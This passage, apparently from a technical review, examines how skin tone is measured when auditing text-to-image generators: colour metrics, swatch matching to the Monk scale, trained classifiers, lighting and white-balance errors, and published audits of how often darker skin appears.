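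Their best evidence comes from the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits taken under controlled lighting of people who reported their own ethnicity. Lightness alone separated the Black and white faces. Black and Indian faces were both dark but differed in hue, with the Black faces yellower. Most Asian faces were on the yellow side, while white and Latino faces varied more in hue. A collection of only Black and white people could therefore cover the whole range of lightness and still leave out many skin colours.

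Hue also held steady when software changed the direction and strength of the light on a face, while L* moved by up to 6 points. That test didn't change the colour of the light, which would affect hue directly. Hue is also harder than lightness to confirm with instruments, since the two hand-held devices in the Chicago rating study agreed well on lightness but poorly on a* and b*. However, hue takes little computation, so there is no good reason to leave it out of an audit that already measures L*.

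### The distance between two colours

The simple form of the colour difference ΔE is the straight-line distance in CIELAB:

ΔE = √((difference in L*)² + (difference in a*)² + (difference in b*)²)

Monk swatch 6 has an L* of 55.1, an a* of 7.8 and a b* of 26.7. The example colour differs from it by 11.0, 7.1 and 3.6, so ΔE is √(120 + 50 + 13), or 13.5. This is far above the threshold of 5 that Wilson and colleagues use for similar tones.

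CIELAB's steps are not perfectly even, and the newer CIEDE2000 formula corrects for some of this. It replaces the differences in a* and b* with differences in chroma (how strong the colour is) and hue. It then divides each difference by a weight that depends on where in the colour space the two colours are:

ΔE₀₀ = √((ΔL ÷ S_L)² + (ΔC ÷ S_C)² + (ΔH ÷ S_H)²)

The full formula has one more term, which matters for blues but is practically zero for skin. For the example colour and Monk 6, the weighted differences are 11.0 ÷ 1.15 for lightness, 0.2 ÷ 2.27 for chroma and 8.5 ÷ 1.25 for hue, which combine to 11.7.

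Values from the two formulas aren't interchangeable, so auditors have to state which one they used. Balestrio's paper describes the matching step as using Euclidean distance, the simple formula, in one place and CIEDE2000 in another.

### How matching to a swatch adds error

To get a Monk score, most programs measure the distance from the face's colour to each of the ten swatches and pick the nearest. The example colour shows how fragile this can be:

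| Measure of distance | To Monk 5 | To Monk 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB values | 51.4 | 57.7 | 5 |
| CIELAB, simple ΔE | 16.4 | 13.5 | 6 |
| CIELAB, CIEDE2000 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 6 |
| ITA | 15° | 24° | 5 |

Neither swatch matches the face well, since Monk 5 is 12 points lighter and Monk 6 is 11 points darker. With the simple ΔE, a face 2 points lighter would be scored as Monk 5, so a slightly brighter exposure could change the score.

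The cause is the spacing of the swatches:

| Monk point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* | 94 | 92 | 93 | 88 | 78 | 55 | 42 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Distance to the next swatch, RGB | 11 | 12 | 30 | 50 | 105 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 24 | – |
| Distance to the next swatch, CIELAB | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 23 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | – |

*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), TikTok's fairness test for text-to-image models, identified this problem. Swatches 5 and 6 take up most of the space in RGB, so a program that picks the nearest swatch assigns most faces to them. In the paper's example, most of a varied set of faces came out as Monk 6. By the distances in the table, either swatch 5 or 6 is the nearest for about 42 percent of the path from swatch 1 to swatch 10. Switching to CIELAB lowers this only to about 36 percent.

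Few real or generated faces have an L* above 90, so a program that doesn't correct for lighting will rarely give a Monk score of 1, 2 or 3. A person rating a pale face might well choose 2, because people allow for the lighting and treat the scale as running from lightest to darkest. Audits of the same images can therefore get quite different Monk scores depending on whether they use software or human raters.

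One partial remedy is to replace the swatches with photographs. The program in *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* compares a face with evenly lit photographs of people at each point on the Monk scale. These photographs have more realistic colours than the printed swatches, but the program's classifications of 45 volunteers still often differed from how the volunteers classified themselves.

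The simpler remedy is to report L* and hue directly instead of using swatches. Mucher and colleagues did this, following Wilson and colleagues, partly because they found neighbouring Monk points hard to tell apart by sampling colours. If a reader needs Monk or PERLA scores for comparison, the auditor can add them and keep the L* values. The auditor should also state which way the scale runs, since Balestrio numbers PERLA from dark to light, the opposite of the standard palette.

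### An early pipeline and its flat results

Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-Eval*, made one of the first attempts to measure skin tone in generated images automatically, and later studies often cite it. Their program located the face and then used a model called TRUST to estimate the skin's albedo, which is its colour with the effect of lighting removed. They computed ITA from the albedo and chose the closest point on the Monk scale.

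They compared the program's skin-tone ratings of Stable Diffusion images with those of two human annotators. The annotators had practised on reference photographs until their ratings were within 0.61 points of the correct tone on average.

| Method | Within 1 point of the annotators | Within 3 points | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean RGB of the face | 8.5% | 66.1% | 2.93 |
| ITA of the estimated albedo | 25.4% | 94.9% | 2.25 |

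The lighting correction helped, but an average gap of 2.25 on a ten-point scale is large. A program that always gave a score of 5 would be within three points of the annotators' score for every face they rated from 2 to 8.

The program's results look a lot like that. Across 83 occupations, the average tone was 5.19 for minDALL-E, 5.13 for Karlo and 5.14 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even farmers, among the darkest groups, averaged only 5.68 to 5.92. Cho and colleagues concluded that all three models had marginalised very light and very dark skin. Given what Jin and colleagues found about Monk 5 and 6, much of that uniformity probably came from the measurement, so the study is weak evidence that these models treat occupations alike.

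Newer audits don't need to copy this pipeline. They can report L* and hue without the Monk step, and Balestrio corrects colour casts from the background instead of estimating albedo. Others have replaced the colour formulas with classifiers trained on human labels.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from images that people have scored, so uneven swatches matter less. If annotators score a face as Monk 3, the classifier can learn to give similar faces the same score, even if the Monk 3 swatch is much paler than the pixels in the image.

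Jin and colleagues predicted the Monk score with a network that combines two other programs. The first is a network trained to recognise a person's broad ancestry group from facial features, whatever the lighting. They trained it on 2,000 generated faces for each of six groups, in dim, natural and bright settings. The second extracts the 15 dominant skin colours from each image and records how much of the skin each one covers, which keeps more information than an average colour would.

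They then trained and tested it on about 11,700 generated images that people had scored on the Monk scale. The table compares its results on the 2,337 test images with those of two other methods. One, from the earlier benchmark HEIM, maps the mean skin colour to the nearest swatch. The other is a general-purpose image model given a description of each tone. Scores within one point count as correct.

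| Method | Precision | Recall | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest swatch (HEIM) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 3.2 |
| General-purpose image model | 0.30 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| INFELM classifier | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The typical errors come from the published mean squared errors, converted back to scale points. A random guess on a ten-point scale is within one point of the correct value about 28 percent of the time, so the nearest-swatch method did only slightly better than chance.

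The improvement is real, but the test images came from the same internal collection as the training images. The result shows that the classifier can reproduce the scores of TikTok's annotators, but other annotators may score the same images differently. The use of ancestry is a bigger concern, because it makes the classifier's score depend partly on facial features that differ between ancestry groups. The classifier may therefore score the same skin as darker on a face with typically African features. Audits measure skin tone partly to separate it from race, and this design mixes the two again.

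Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, offer a classifier with public training data. Their dataset has 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people from existing face collections, including one of African faces to supply the darker tones that most datasets lack. One annotator gave every person a single Monk score, using reference photographs and a ten-page protocol that forbade guessing from race or lighting. Two others rescored 1,000 of the people, 100 at each point on the scale. Annotators gave the same score only 38.8 percent of the time, but were within one point 88 percent of the time.

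The classifier, SkinToneNet, is a standard image-recognition network that Matias and colleagues adapted to predict the Monk score from the whole photograph. They tested it on people it had not seen in training and on outside collections:

| Test photographs | Exact score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, new people | 43% | 87% |
| Monk Skin Tone Examples | 40% | 86% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26% | 71% |
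| FACET | 27% | 70% |
| Random guess | 10% | 28% |

On its own dataset, SkinToneNet comes about as close to the main annotator as the other two annotators do, which is probably near the best possible result for this task. It does clearly worse on two of the three outside collections. Older methods do much worse still. A colour-matching program written for social scientists was right 12 percent of the time and within one point 28 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

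The same paper explains why some published classifiers seem almost perfect. When photographs of the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, SkinToneNet's average accuracy across the ten tones was 91 percent. That version scored 36 percent on people who were not in its training data, because it had learned to recognise individuals rather than skin tones.

Matias and colleagues used SkinToneNet to audit collections of face photographs and did not test it on generated images. It could well work on them, since modern generated portraits look like photographs, but it is risky for comparing prompts because it uses information from outside the skin, probably about the lighting. Using the whole photograph instead of only the skin raised the share of estimates within one point of the labelled tone from 76 to 90 percent, with each tone weighted equally. Their maps of which pixels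 influence the result centre on the face, but if the prompt "a poor person" also produces a dim street and worn clothes, those could shift the score too. Running the classifier on cropped faces as well would show whether they do.

### Testing the software on the audit's own images

*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), a study of face recognition, compared lightness estimated from photographs with readings from a device made to measure skin. The estimates varied significantly between photographs of the same person, and the study concluded that uncontrolled photographs are not an appropriate way to measure skin tone. For generated images, the best available check on software estimates is human ratings of the audit's own images.

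For this check, raters can score perhaps 200 of the images by the protocol for rating by eye, including extra images from the dark end if the model rarely produces dark skin. Researchers can then count how often the software and the raters disagree about which faces are dark. These error rates matter most when dark skin is rare. Suppose 5 percent of a model's images show dark skin, and the software misses 20 percent of the dark faces and wrongly calls 3 percent of the light faces dark. Of 1,000 images, it will correctly flag 40 dark faces and wrongly flag about 29 light ones. The audit will then report that 6.9 percent of the images show dark skin, and more than two fifths of the faces counted as dark will be light.

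Researchers can correct the share if they know both error rates:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

Here that is (0.0685 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.03 − 0.20), which recovers the original 5 percent. The correction works only if the error rates come from images like the ones in the audit. If another model produces portraits with different lighting, or a prompt puts people in darker settings, the error rates have to be measured again on a new set of hand-rated images.

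## Lighting, colour casts and make-up

L*, ITA and hue are all computed from the colour stored in a pixel. In a photograph, that colour depends on the skin, the light falling on it, and the exposure and colour balance, which the camera sets and an editor may change afterwards. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (Feng, Bolkart and colleagues, 2022) treats the result as the skin's albedo, or reflectance, multiplied by the light that reaches it. A program has only the product to work with, and dark skin in bright light can give exactly the same pixel as light skin in dim light.

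Researchers who photograph real people can control the light. Mbatha, Booysen and Theart (2024), in *Skin Tone Estimation under Diverse Lighting Conditions*, fixed the exposure and white balance of a single phone, measured the spectrum of each lamp and hung a chart of reference colours near the sitter. A generated portrait has no lamp, camera or chart. It often has soft shadows and the warm colours of a film still, and the auditor has to guess how the same face would look in plain light.

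### What a change of light does to one colour

The example colour (200, 150, 120) has an L* of 66.1 and an ITA of 34.9 degrees. If the light on the face changes by a factor *s* and nothing else changes, the new values follow a simple rule, which holds for all but nearly black colours:

new L* = (L* + 16) × ∛*s* − 16

new a* = a* × ∛*s*

new b* = b* × ∛*s*

| Light on the face | L* | b* | Hue angle | ITA | ITA class | Nearest Monk swatch (simple ΔE) |
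|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 73.6 | 25.3 | 57° | 43.1° | Light | 5 |
| Unchanged | 66.1 | 23.1 | 57° | 34.9° | Intermediate | 6 |
| 0.7 times | 56.9 | 20.5 | 57° | 18.6° | Tan | 6 |
| 0.5 times | 49.2 | 18.4 | 57° | −2.6° | Brown | 7 |

The skin is the same in every row, but it falls into four ITA classes. Halving the light is a one-stop change, which is routine in photography. Cutting the light by 21 percent takes this face below an L* of 60, the usual line between light and dark skin. The Monk score changes less, but only because swatches 5 and 6 are so far apart that one of them stays the nearest match over a wide range of light.

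The hue angle doesn't change, because a* and b* shrink in the same proportion. This is why hue stayed stable when Thong and colleagues relit faces in software.

A colour cast can change ITA while barely changing L*. Suppose warm light cuts the blue by 30 percent, so the stored colour becomes (200, 150, 101). L* falls only from 66.1 to 65.8, but b* rises from 23.1 to 32.8. ITA falls to 25.7 degrees, which is classed as "tan", and the hue angle rises from 57 to 69 degrees. For skin with an L* below 50, the same cast would raise ITA.

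An auditor who reports L* and hue separately can tell a dimmer picture from a yellower one, as long as the people depicted are comparable. ITA alone can't distinguish the two, because both change its value.

### The same people under different cameras and lamps

The largest shifts in measured skin tone in the literature come from cameras. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* used photographs of 345 people taken on nine devices in one day, along with photographs from the previous one to five years. All were taken at the same test site under standard office lighting. The lightness (L*) of a single person's face still varied by an average of 38 points for Black participants and 39 for white participants, while the average difference between the two groups was only 13 points.

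Those ranges run from the lightest to the darkest of about 18 photographs per person, so two photographs picked at random would usually differ by less. The biggest improvement came when the researchers adjusted for the device, subtracting each device's average face lightness and adding back the overall average. This works because the same people were photographed with every camera. An auditor who treated each image model as a camera and did the same would erase the difference between models that the audit is meant to find.

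Such errors can also lead researchers to the wrong cause. The same study simulated face-recognition scores that depended on a person's sex, age and skin lightness, but not race. It then fitted regressions that could also include race. When lightness came from a calibrated skin sensor, 97.2 percent of the best-fitting models included lightness and 16.5 percent included race. When it came from the loosely controlled photographs, the figures were 29.2 percent and 99.6 percent. Auditors who record both a racial label and a noisy measurement of skin tone could similarly conclude that a model responds to race when it responds to tone.

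The size of the error can also depend on skin tone. In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) extracted skin colours from 827 studio portraits, applied them to a virtual human in a game engine and rendered the figure under three lighting set-ups. They found consistently larger colour errors for darker skin. The way the engine renders skin may account for some of the difference, so the result doesn't apply directly to an audit. But the ITA formula alone can produce large shifts for dark skin. A face with an L* of 30 and a b* of 12 has an ITA of −59 degrees, and doubling the light raises it to −28 degrees, which moves it from "dark" to "brown".

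Lighting also affects skin-tone estimates for computer-generated faces. *Improving the Accuracy of Beauty Product Recommendations by Assessing Face Illumination Quality* (2023) rendered six synthetic faces from different parts of the Monk scale and found that the estimated tone of the same face could differ significantly between good and bad light.

A trained network can handle varied lighting much better if its training pictures include the kinds of light it will be used on. Mbatha and colleagues photographed 285 people under 15 lighting conditions, made from fluorescent, LED and halogen lamps, and trained a network to predict each person's Monk score. Under each type of lamp, 96 to 99 percent of its estimates were within two points of the label. Lamp colour still affected accuracy at the ends of the scale, with cool fluorescent light giving the smallest errors for people at Monk 1 to 3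 and the largest for people at Monk 8 to 10. A generator can produce images lit by candles, neon or a sunset, none of which were in that network's training pictures.

### How far people discount the light

Human raters make some allowance for lighting. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues photographed 19 people who span the Monk scale for *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023). They took all the pictures of each person within four hours so that a tan could not develop or fade. Ellis Monk picked the picture that best showed each person's tone and approved its score, and the team paired it with a badly lit picture of the same person. Five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated each picture.

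The median of the 25 ratings differed from Monk's own score by an average of 0.78 points, for both the well-lit and the badly lit pictures. Bad light slightly lowered agreement between raters. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single rater ranged across countries from .90 to .96 for the well-lit pictures and from .82 to .95 for the badly lit ones.

This is good evidence that trained people handle difficult lighting far better than simple colour formulas do. But an average distance doesn't show whether ratings are too dark or too light. If dim light made every score half a point darker, some ratings would move away from Monk's and others towards his, and the average distance might not change. The half-point error would still affect an audit that compares dim pictures with bright ones.

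Raters in this study also saw the whole picture, with a box around the person, which gave them evidence about the lighting. A cropped head gives raters less of that evidence. An auditor can measure the effect of cropping by having a sample of images rated both ways.

Schumann and colleagues suggest using five raters, drawn from at least five regions, for well-lit pictures and ten for badly lit ones. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India mostly gave one person a score of 3 to 5, while those in the United States gave the same person 5 to 7. The choice of raters affected that person's score more than the lighting did.

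The brightness and colour of the raters' room can also make skin look lighter or darker, so *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* recommends standardised artificial light of 5,000 to 6,500 kelvin, which is close to daylight. That advice is for rating people in person, but the same kind of light suits rating pictures on a screen.

### White balance

White balance removes a colour cast by scaling the red, green and blue channels. The software must first identify which colour in the picture should be neutral.

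The grey-world method assumes that the whole picture averages out to grey. This is reasonable for a street or a landscape, but wrong for a portrait. Suppose the example face fills half the frame, in front of a plain grey wall (170, 170, 170), in perfectly neutral light. The skin makes the average reddish, so the software reduces red and increases blue. This raises the skin's ITA from 35 to 48 degrees and changes its category from "intermediate" to "light", although the original colours were correct. A tighter crop makes the error larger.

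When Mbatha and colleagues retrained their network on pictures corrected by the grey-world method, the share of estimates within half a Monk point of the label fell from 58.1 to 55.1 percent. The validation pictures showed only about a hundred people, so the drop could be due to chance. But the result gives no reason to use the method, even in a studio with a grey backdrop.

Software can instead ignore the face and treat the brightest background pixels as white, as Balestrio did in the 2026 audit of two commercial models. In the warm-cast example, a white wall would be about (255, 255, 218). Scaling the blue channel until the wall is white would recover the original skin colour exactly.

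The method goes wrong if the wall really is cream. The stored colour is again (255, 255, 218), but now the light is neutral and the software removes a cast that isn't there. The example face goes from 35 degrees to 54, which is almost "very light". Sunset skies and coloured lamps cause similar errors. An overexposed window causes the opposite error. Its pixels have reached 255 in all three channels, so they look neutral whatever the colour of the light, and the software leaves a real cast in place. The light on the background may also differ from the light on the face, which is common in cinematic pictures.

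Background correction worked very well in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*. The researchers photographed each person with a single webcam in front of a neutral grey background, and corrected the face's lightness by the lightness of the background. The corrected lightness correlated at .92 with the skin sensor's readings, against .45 for the loosely controlled photographs. But the correction relied on knowing that the background was the same grey in every picture. An auditor can ask a model for a grey background, but the model may draw a lighter grey in one picture than in another, and nobody can tell from the pictures whether the wall is paler or the light is brighter.

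### Equalising lightness

Histogram equalisation spreads a picture's lightness values over the whole range from dark to light. In its basic form, it replaces each pixel's lightness with its rank in the picture, so the new value depends on everything else in the frame.

Suppose a face with an average L* of 40 fills 40 percent of a picture. In front of a black curtain, the face pixels are the lightest 40 percent, and equalisation moves their average to about 80. In front of a white wall, they are the darkest 40 percent, and their average moves to about 20. Blending the original and equalised pictures equally gives the same face an average L* of about 60 against the curtain and 30 against the wall, a difference of 30 points.

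Balestrio used a gentler version of equalisation, which works on small tiles and limits how far it stretches the contrast, and then blended the result equally with the original image. The shifts would be much smaller than in this example, but the method still changes the skin tone the audit sets out to measure, by an amount that depends on the hair, clothes and background. Equalisation can help a face detector find a face in a dark picture, but the auditor should measure the skin from the original pixels.

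### Estimating the skin apart from the light

TRUST, Feng and colleagues' program, tries to solve the problem directly by estimating the albedo. One network estimates the strength and colour of the light from the whole picture. Another uses that estimate to work out the albedo from the face. Training penalised the program for inferring different lights for two faces in the same picture, so it learned to attribute differences between the faces to skin. Feng and colleagues also replaced the usual statistical model of faces, built from 200 white people, with one built from 54 scans that cover the full range of skin tones.

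They tested it on 2,163 faces in scenes they rendered from 3D scans, so they knew the approximate albedo. The table shows the average ITA error in degrees for TRUST and three earlier programs.

| Program | All faces | Very light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 13.9 | 11.9 | 18.2 |
| MGCNet | 21.4 | 20.0 | 55.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | 22.6 | 8.9 | 69.9 |
| DECA | 28.7 | 9.3 | 84.1 |

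The older programs mostly treated dark skin as light skin in dim light, and TRUST largely fixed this. But its average error of 14 degrees is as wide as the whole "light" class (41 to 55 degrees). TRUST can therefore help to compare large groups of pictures, but it often puts a single face in the wrong class. This is consistent with the DALL-Eval audit, where scores corrected with TRUST still differed from the annotators' by more than two points on the Monk scale on average.

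TRUST also depends on the scene. Feng and colleagues note that its assumption of one light for the whole picture fails when some faces are in shadow. Portraits with a plain background, which many auditors request because the skin is easier to measure, give it little information about the light. The image model may also have made the light inconsistent across the picture.

Small errors in the estimated light can change the measured skin tone a lot. In *Learning Illumination from Diverse Portraits* (2020), a network that estimated lighting from portraits underestimated the light on very dark skin and overestimated it on very light skin, by about 20 percent in each case. Dividing the pixels by those estimates would make dark skin too light and light skin too dark, so the skin tones in a model's pictures would look less varied than they are. For the example colour, underestimating the light by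 20 percent gives an ITA of 42 degrees, which is classed as "light", and overestimating it by 20 percent gives 27 degrees, which is classed as "tan".

Other researchers have avoided estimating the light. *SREDS* (2021) separates the shine on the skin's surface from the colour that comes from within it, and doesn't need a constant background. Its scores for the same person varied less than ITA values did, though they still varied more when the lighting changed. Matias and colleagues report that their network, which learns from the whole photograph, can still fail on photographs with harsh shadows, over- or underexposure, or strong colour casts. They also warn that a person with the darkest tone on the Monk scale may look like a 3 in intense light.

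None of these methods is reliable enough to replace the uncorrected measurement. They are most useful as a second opinion on the same pictures.

### Make-up, retouching and drawn styles

Blusher, bronzer and foundation change the skin colour a viewer sees, and correcting for lighting does not remove their effect. Make-up also affects instrument readings. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, nobody cleaned participants' faces before the sensor readings, so the readings include any make-up they were wearing.

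A generated picture has no bare face beneath the make-up, so the auditor has to decide whether make-up counts as part of the person's apparent tone, and should apply the same rule to every picture. Make-up matters most for comparisons between women and men. Balestrio measured darker skin on the women, and thinks blusher and warm make-up on the cheeks explain part of the gap.

The effect of make-up on measured skin tone depends on the rule that reduces the face to one colour. If blusher lowers L* by 8 points over a fifth of the skin, the mean falls by 1.6 points, but the colour of the largest cluster may not change. Measuring the forehead and each cheek separately can help distinguish blusher from side lighting. Side lighting usually makes one cheek darker than the other, while blusher makes both cheeks redder than the forehead. This check can't separate blusher from flushed skin, which looks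 much the same.

Skin smoothing removes pores, freckles and blemishes. It barely changes the average colour of an evenly lit face, but it blurs the edges of shadows, so a program that drops the darkest pixels may discard less shadow than it should. Retouching that lightens the skin is a bigger problem, because lightened skin in a generated picture can't be distinguished from naturally lighter skin.

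Compression has little effect on an average over thousands of skin pixels. JPEG files usually store colour in less detail than brightness, so the errors are mostly near the lips and hairline. A slightly smaller skin mask avoids most of them. Screenshots and social-media copies are riskier because the software may have changed the colours. Auditors should save the original file the service returns.

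Jin and colleagues say that the variety of styles in generated images can cause errors in skin-tone measurement. A black-and-white portrait has no skin colour to measure, and a sepia one gives everyone the same hue. In a cartoon or an oil painting, the face may be green or orange on purpose. Auditors should count these images separately and report the number, since a model may use a photographic style more often for some subjects than for others.

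### Checks to run

The easiest check is to analyse the images with and without the lighting correction and publish both results. Balestrio reports that warm light and colour grading made the uncorrected pixels measure darker, but the tables give only corrected scores, so readers can't tell how much of the lightness comes from the correction.

An auditor can also test how much the result depends on exposure without generating new images, by applying the rule for L* to every measurement. Suppose the L* values of a model's faces are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 8. About 23 percent of the faces are below 60 and count as dark. With 20 percent less light on every face, that share rises to 49 percent. The difference between two prompts' means is much less sensitive to exposure. If the means are 66 and 58, the same loss of light reduces the difference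 only from 8 points to 7.4.

This test assumes that the light changes equally for every picture. If one prompt may also darken the scene, the auditor can regenerate a subset with words such as "even, neutral daylight" added to both prompts, much as Wilson and colleagues did throughout their audit. If the gap stays about the same, lighting probably doesn't explain it. If the gap shrinks, either the lighting was responsible or the extra words changed whom the model drew, and rating both sets by eye can help to tell which.

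Relighting software can provide a further check by showing one face under several lights. The measured tone should stay about the same, and its spread across the lights shows how much error remains after the correction. The subset needs to include faces of every tone. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an advanced face-relighting program tended to lighten dark skin, so raters should look at the relit faces before anyone uses them to judge the measurement.

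For each check, the audit should report how many pictures changed class and in which direction. The average can stay the same even if 50 faces became darker and 50 became lighter. If 23 percent of the pictures are classed as dark under one reasonable way of handling the lighting and 35 percent under another, the auditor should publish the result as a range of 23 to 35 percent.

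## How often darker skin appears when the prompt does not ask for it

Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers published three audits of how often image generators show darker skin when the prompt doesn't mention it. The pictures were of hospital staff, patients with skin diseases, and people described only by phrases such as "a person". In each audit, the researchers concluded that the models mostly draw light-skinned people, and the evidence supports this for most of the models. The size of the shortfall in darker skin is much less certain, because it depends on where the researchers drew the line between light and dark skin and which population they compared the pictures with.

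### Hospital staff

In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (2026), Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues tested the July 2025 versions of DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Google's Gemini. They used plain prompts, such as "a photo of an anesthesiologist", for ten jobs in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, from resident to head of department. For each job, each product made 100 portraits and 10 group pictures of ten people. The team kept all 4,000 portraits and 400 group pictures.

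Two anaesthetists scored every person on the Massey-Martin scale and grouped the scores as light (1 to 3), medium (4 to 7) or dark (8 to 10). On average, 70.7 percent of the people had light skin, 26.5 percent medium and 2.9 percent dark. The light share ranged from 60.8 to 78 percent. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney produced the most light skin, and Leonardo's results varied a little more from job to job. The products differed less in the group pictures, but light skin was still the most common in all of them.

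Beldagli and colleagues also write that senior staff were almost exclusively light-skinned. That is hard to reconcile with a range that stops at 78 percent, unless the figures in that range are averages over jobs. The claim is difficult to check from the text because they plot the job-by-job figures for the portraits on radar charts.

The two raters agreed more than 95 percent of the time, but that figure covers sex, age and ethnicity as well as skin tone. Only 2.9 percent of the portraits, about 116, were in the dark group, so the raters could have disagreed on every one of them and still agreed on 97 percent of skin-tone labels. Beldagli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate agreement separately for each feature. Agreement on some features may have been lower. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, a similar audit of pictures of critical-care doctors, raters who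 sorted people by sex and race reached only weak to moderate agreement on the adult specialists.

### Where the groups begin and end

Beldagli and colleagues describe dark skin as under-represented, but they had no reference population for skin tone. They compared their results with earlier audits and list the lack of workforce data as a limitation. The American National Election Studies (ANES) counts from the psoriasis audit use the same scale, so they can be divided into the same three groups.

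| Group | Pictures of hospital staff | ANES 2012, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Light (1–3) | 70.7% | 60.3% |
| Medium (4–7) | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Dark (8–10) | 2.9% | 7.8% |

The pictures have about 1.2 times as much light skin as the survey and a little over a third as much dark skin. The difference would therefore sound mild in a headline about light skin and severe in one about dark skin.

The survey's own share of dark skin depends heavily on where the dark group starts:

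| "Dark" starts at point | Lightness (L*) of that swatch | Share of ANES respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 39.7% |
| 5 | 47 | 28.5% |
| 6 | 42 | 20.8% |
| 7 | 33 | 14.2% |
| 8 | 30 | 7.8% |
| 9 | 30 | 2.6% |

Counting skin as dark from point 9 instead of point 8 cuts the dark share by two thirds, even though the two swatches are equally light. The usual pixel cut-off, an L* of 60, falls between points 3 and 4. With that cut-off, 29.4 percent of the hospital staff would count as dark instead of 2.9 percent, as would 39.7 percent of the survey.

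Sorting skin tones into three broad groups also hides differences within each group. A model that drew every face at point 1 and a model that drew every face at point 3 would both score 100 percent light, although the two swatches are 24 points of lightness apart. This can matter in practice, since nearly all of Midjourney's pictures in the psoriasis audit were at points 1 and 2.

The survey may also have scored people about half a point too light, because its interviewers worked from memory. If half the respondents at each point belong one point higher, the survey's light share falls to 53 percent and its dark share rises to 11 percent. If Beldagli's raters had the chart in front of them, the real gap is wider than the one in the first table.

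Workforce data are a more obvious comparison than voters for pictures of anaesthetists. The critical-care audit compared pictures from three generators with US figures for the specialty, and none of the generators matched on sex and race. Those figures don't include skin tone, but the ANES counts allow a rough guess for doctors. The survey has 155 people at points 8 to 10 and about 460 Black respondents, so even if all 155 were Black, only about a third of the Black respondents would be at those points. Nizam and Davis's system gave a figure of 5.8 percent Black for doctors, and a third of that is about 2 percent of the profession. Doctors of South Asian descent would raise that share somewhat.

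The 2.9 percent figure may be close to the actual share of US doctors who have dark skin, but it would be far too low for Nigeria. The audit shows that these products draw mostly light-skinned hospital staff, but it does not establish that they draw a smaller share of dark-skinned staff than a given country employs.

### "A person" from two commercial models

In January 2026, Balestrio tested two commercial models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. For each of the four neutral prompts, the table gives the mean Monk score, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the percentage of pictures at each Fitzpatrick type.

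| Model | Prompt | Monk mean | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | A human being | 3.50 (1.51) | 27.0 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT | A person | 3.52 (1.48) | 29.8 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT | An individual | 3.85 (1.38) | 27.8 | 62.3 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT | Someone | 3.42 (1.45) | 32.8 | 60.2 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | A human being | 4.16 (1.49) | 5.2 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
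| Gemini | A person | 5.14 (0.61) | 4.2 | 24.2 | 53.5 | 17.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | An individual | 4.46 (1.68) | 3.5 | 47.8 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemini | Someone | 4.49 (1.34) | 13.2 | 56.0 | 19.8 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

About 92 percent of the GPT pictures were type I or II, and only 4 of the 1,600 were type IV or darker. Of the Gemini pictures, 55 percent were type I or II and 245 (15 percent) were type IV or darker, but only 33 were type V or VI.

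Which Gemini prompt appears to give the darkest skin depends on whether the comparison uses the average tone or the share of darker faces. "A person" has the highest mean Monk score because nearly all its pictures have a similar medium-light tone. "An individual" has more faces at type IV or above (24.5 percent, against 17.9 percent for "a person"), but its mean is lower because it also has many more very light ones. The share is the better measure of how often darker skin appears.

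Balestrio also published the U statistic from a Mann-Whitney rank test. Dividing U by the number of possible pairs of pictures, 1,600 × 1,600, gives the probability that a random Gemini picture is darker than a random picture from the other model, counting ties as half. That probability is 74 percent by Fitzpatrick type and 63 percent by PERLA score. The measured colours are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the choice of swatches.

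### Faces labelled white with a Monk score of 5

Balestrio reports that more than 96 percent of the people in the images were white. DeepFace, a free software library that guesses race from a face, produced the labels, and he treats them as consistent proxies rather than as the truth. It labelled 1,535 of Gemini's 1,600 faces white. Yet Gemini's mean Monk score for "a person" was 5.14, about halfway along a scale that runs from the lightest skin to the darkest.

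Part of this conflict comes from the wide gap between Monk swatches 5 and 6. By lightness alone, a face with an L* of 70 is matched to Monk 5, although it counts as light by the usual cut-off of 60. A mean of 5.14 with a standard deviation of only 0.61 implies that most of these faces were matched to swatch 5.

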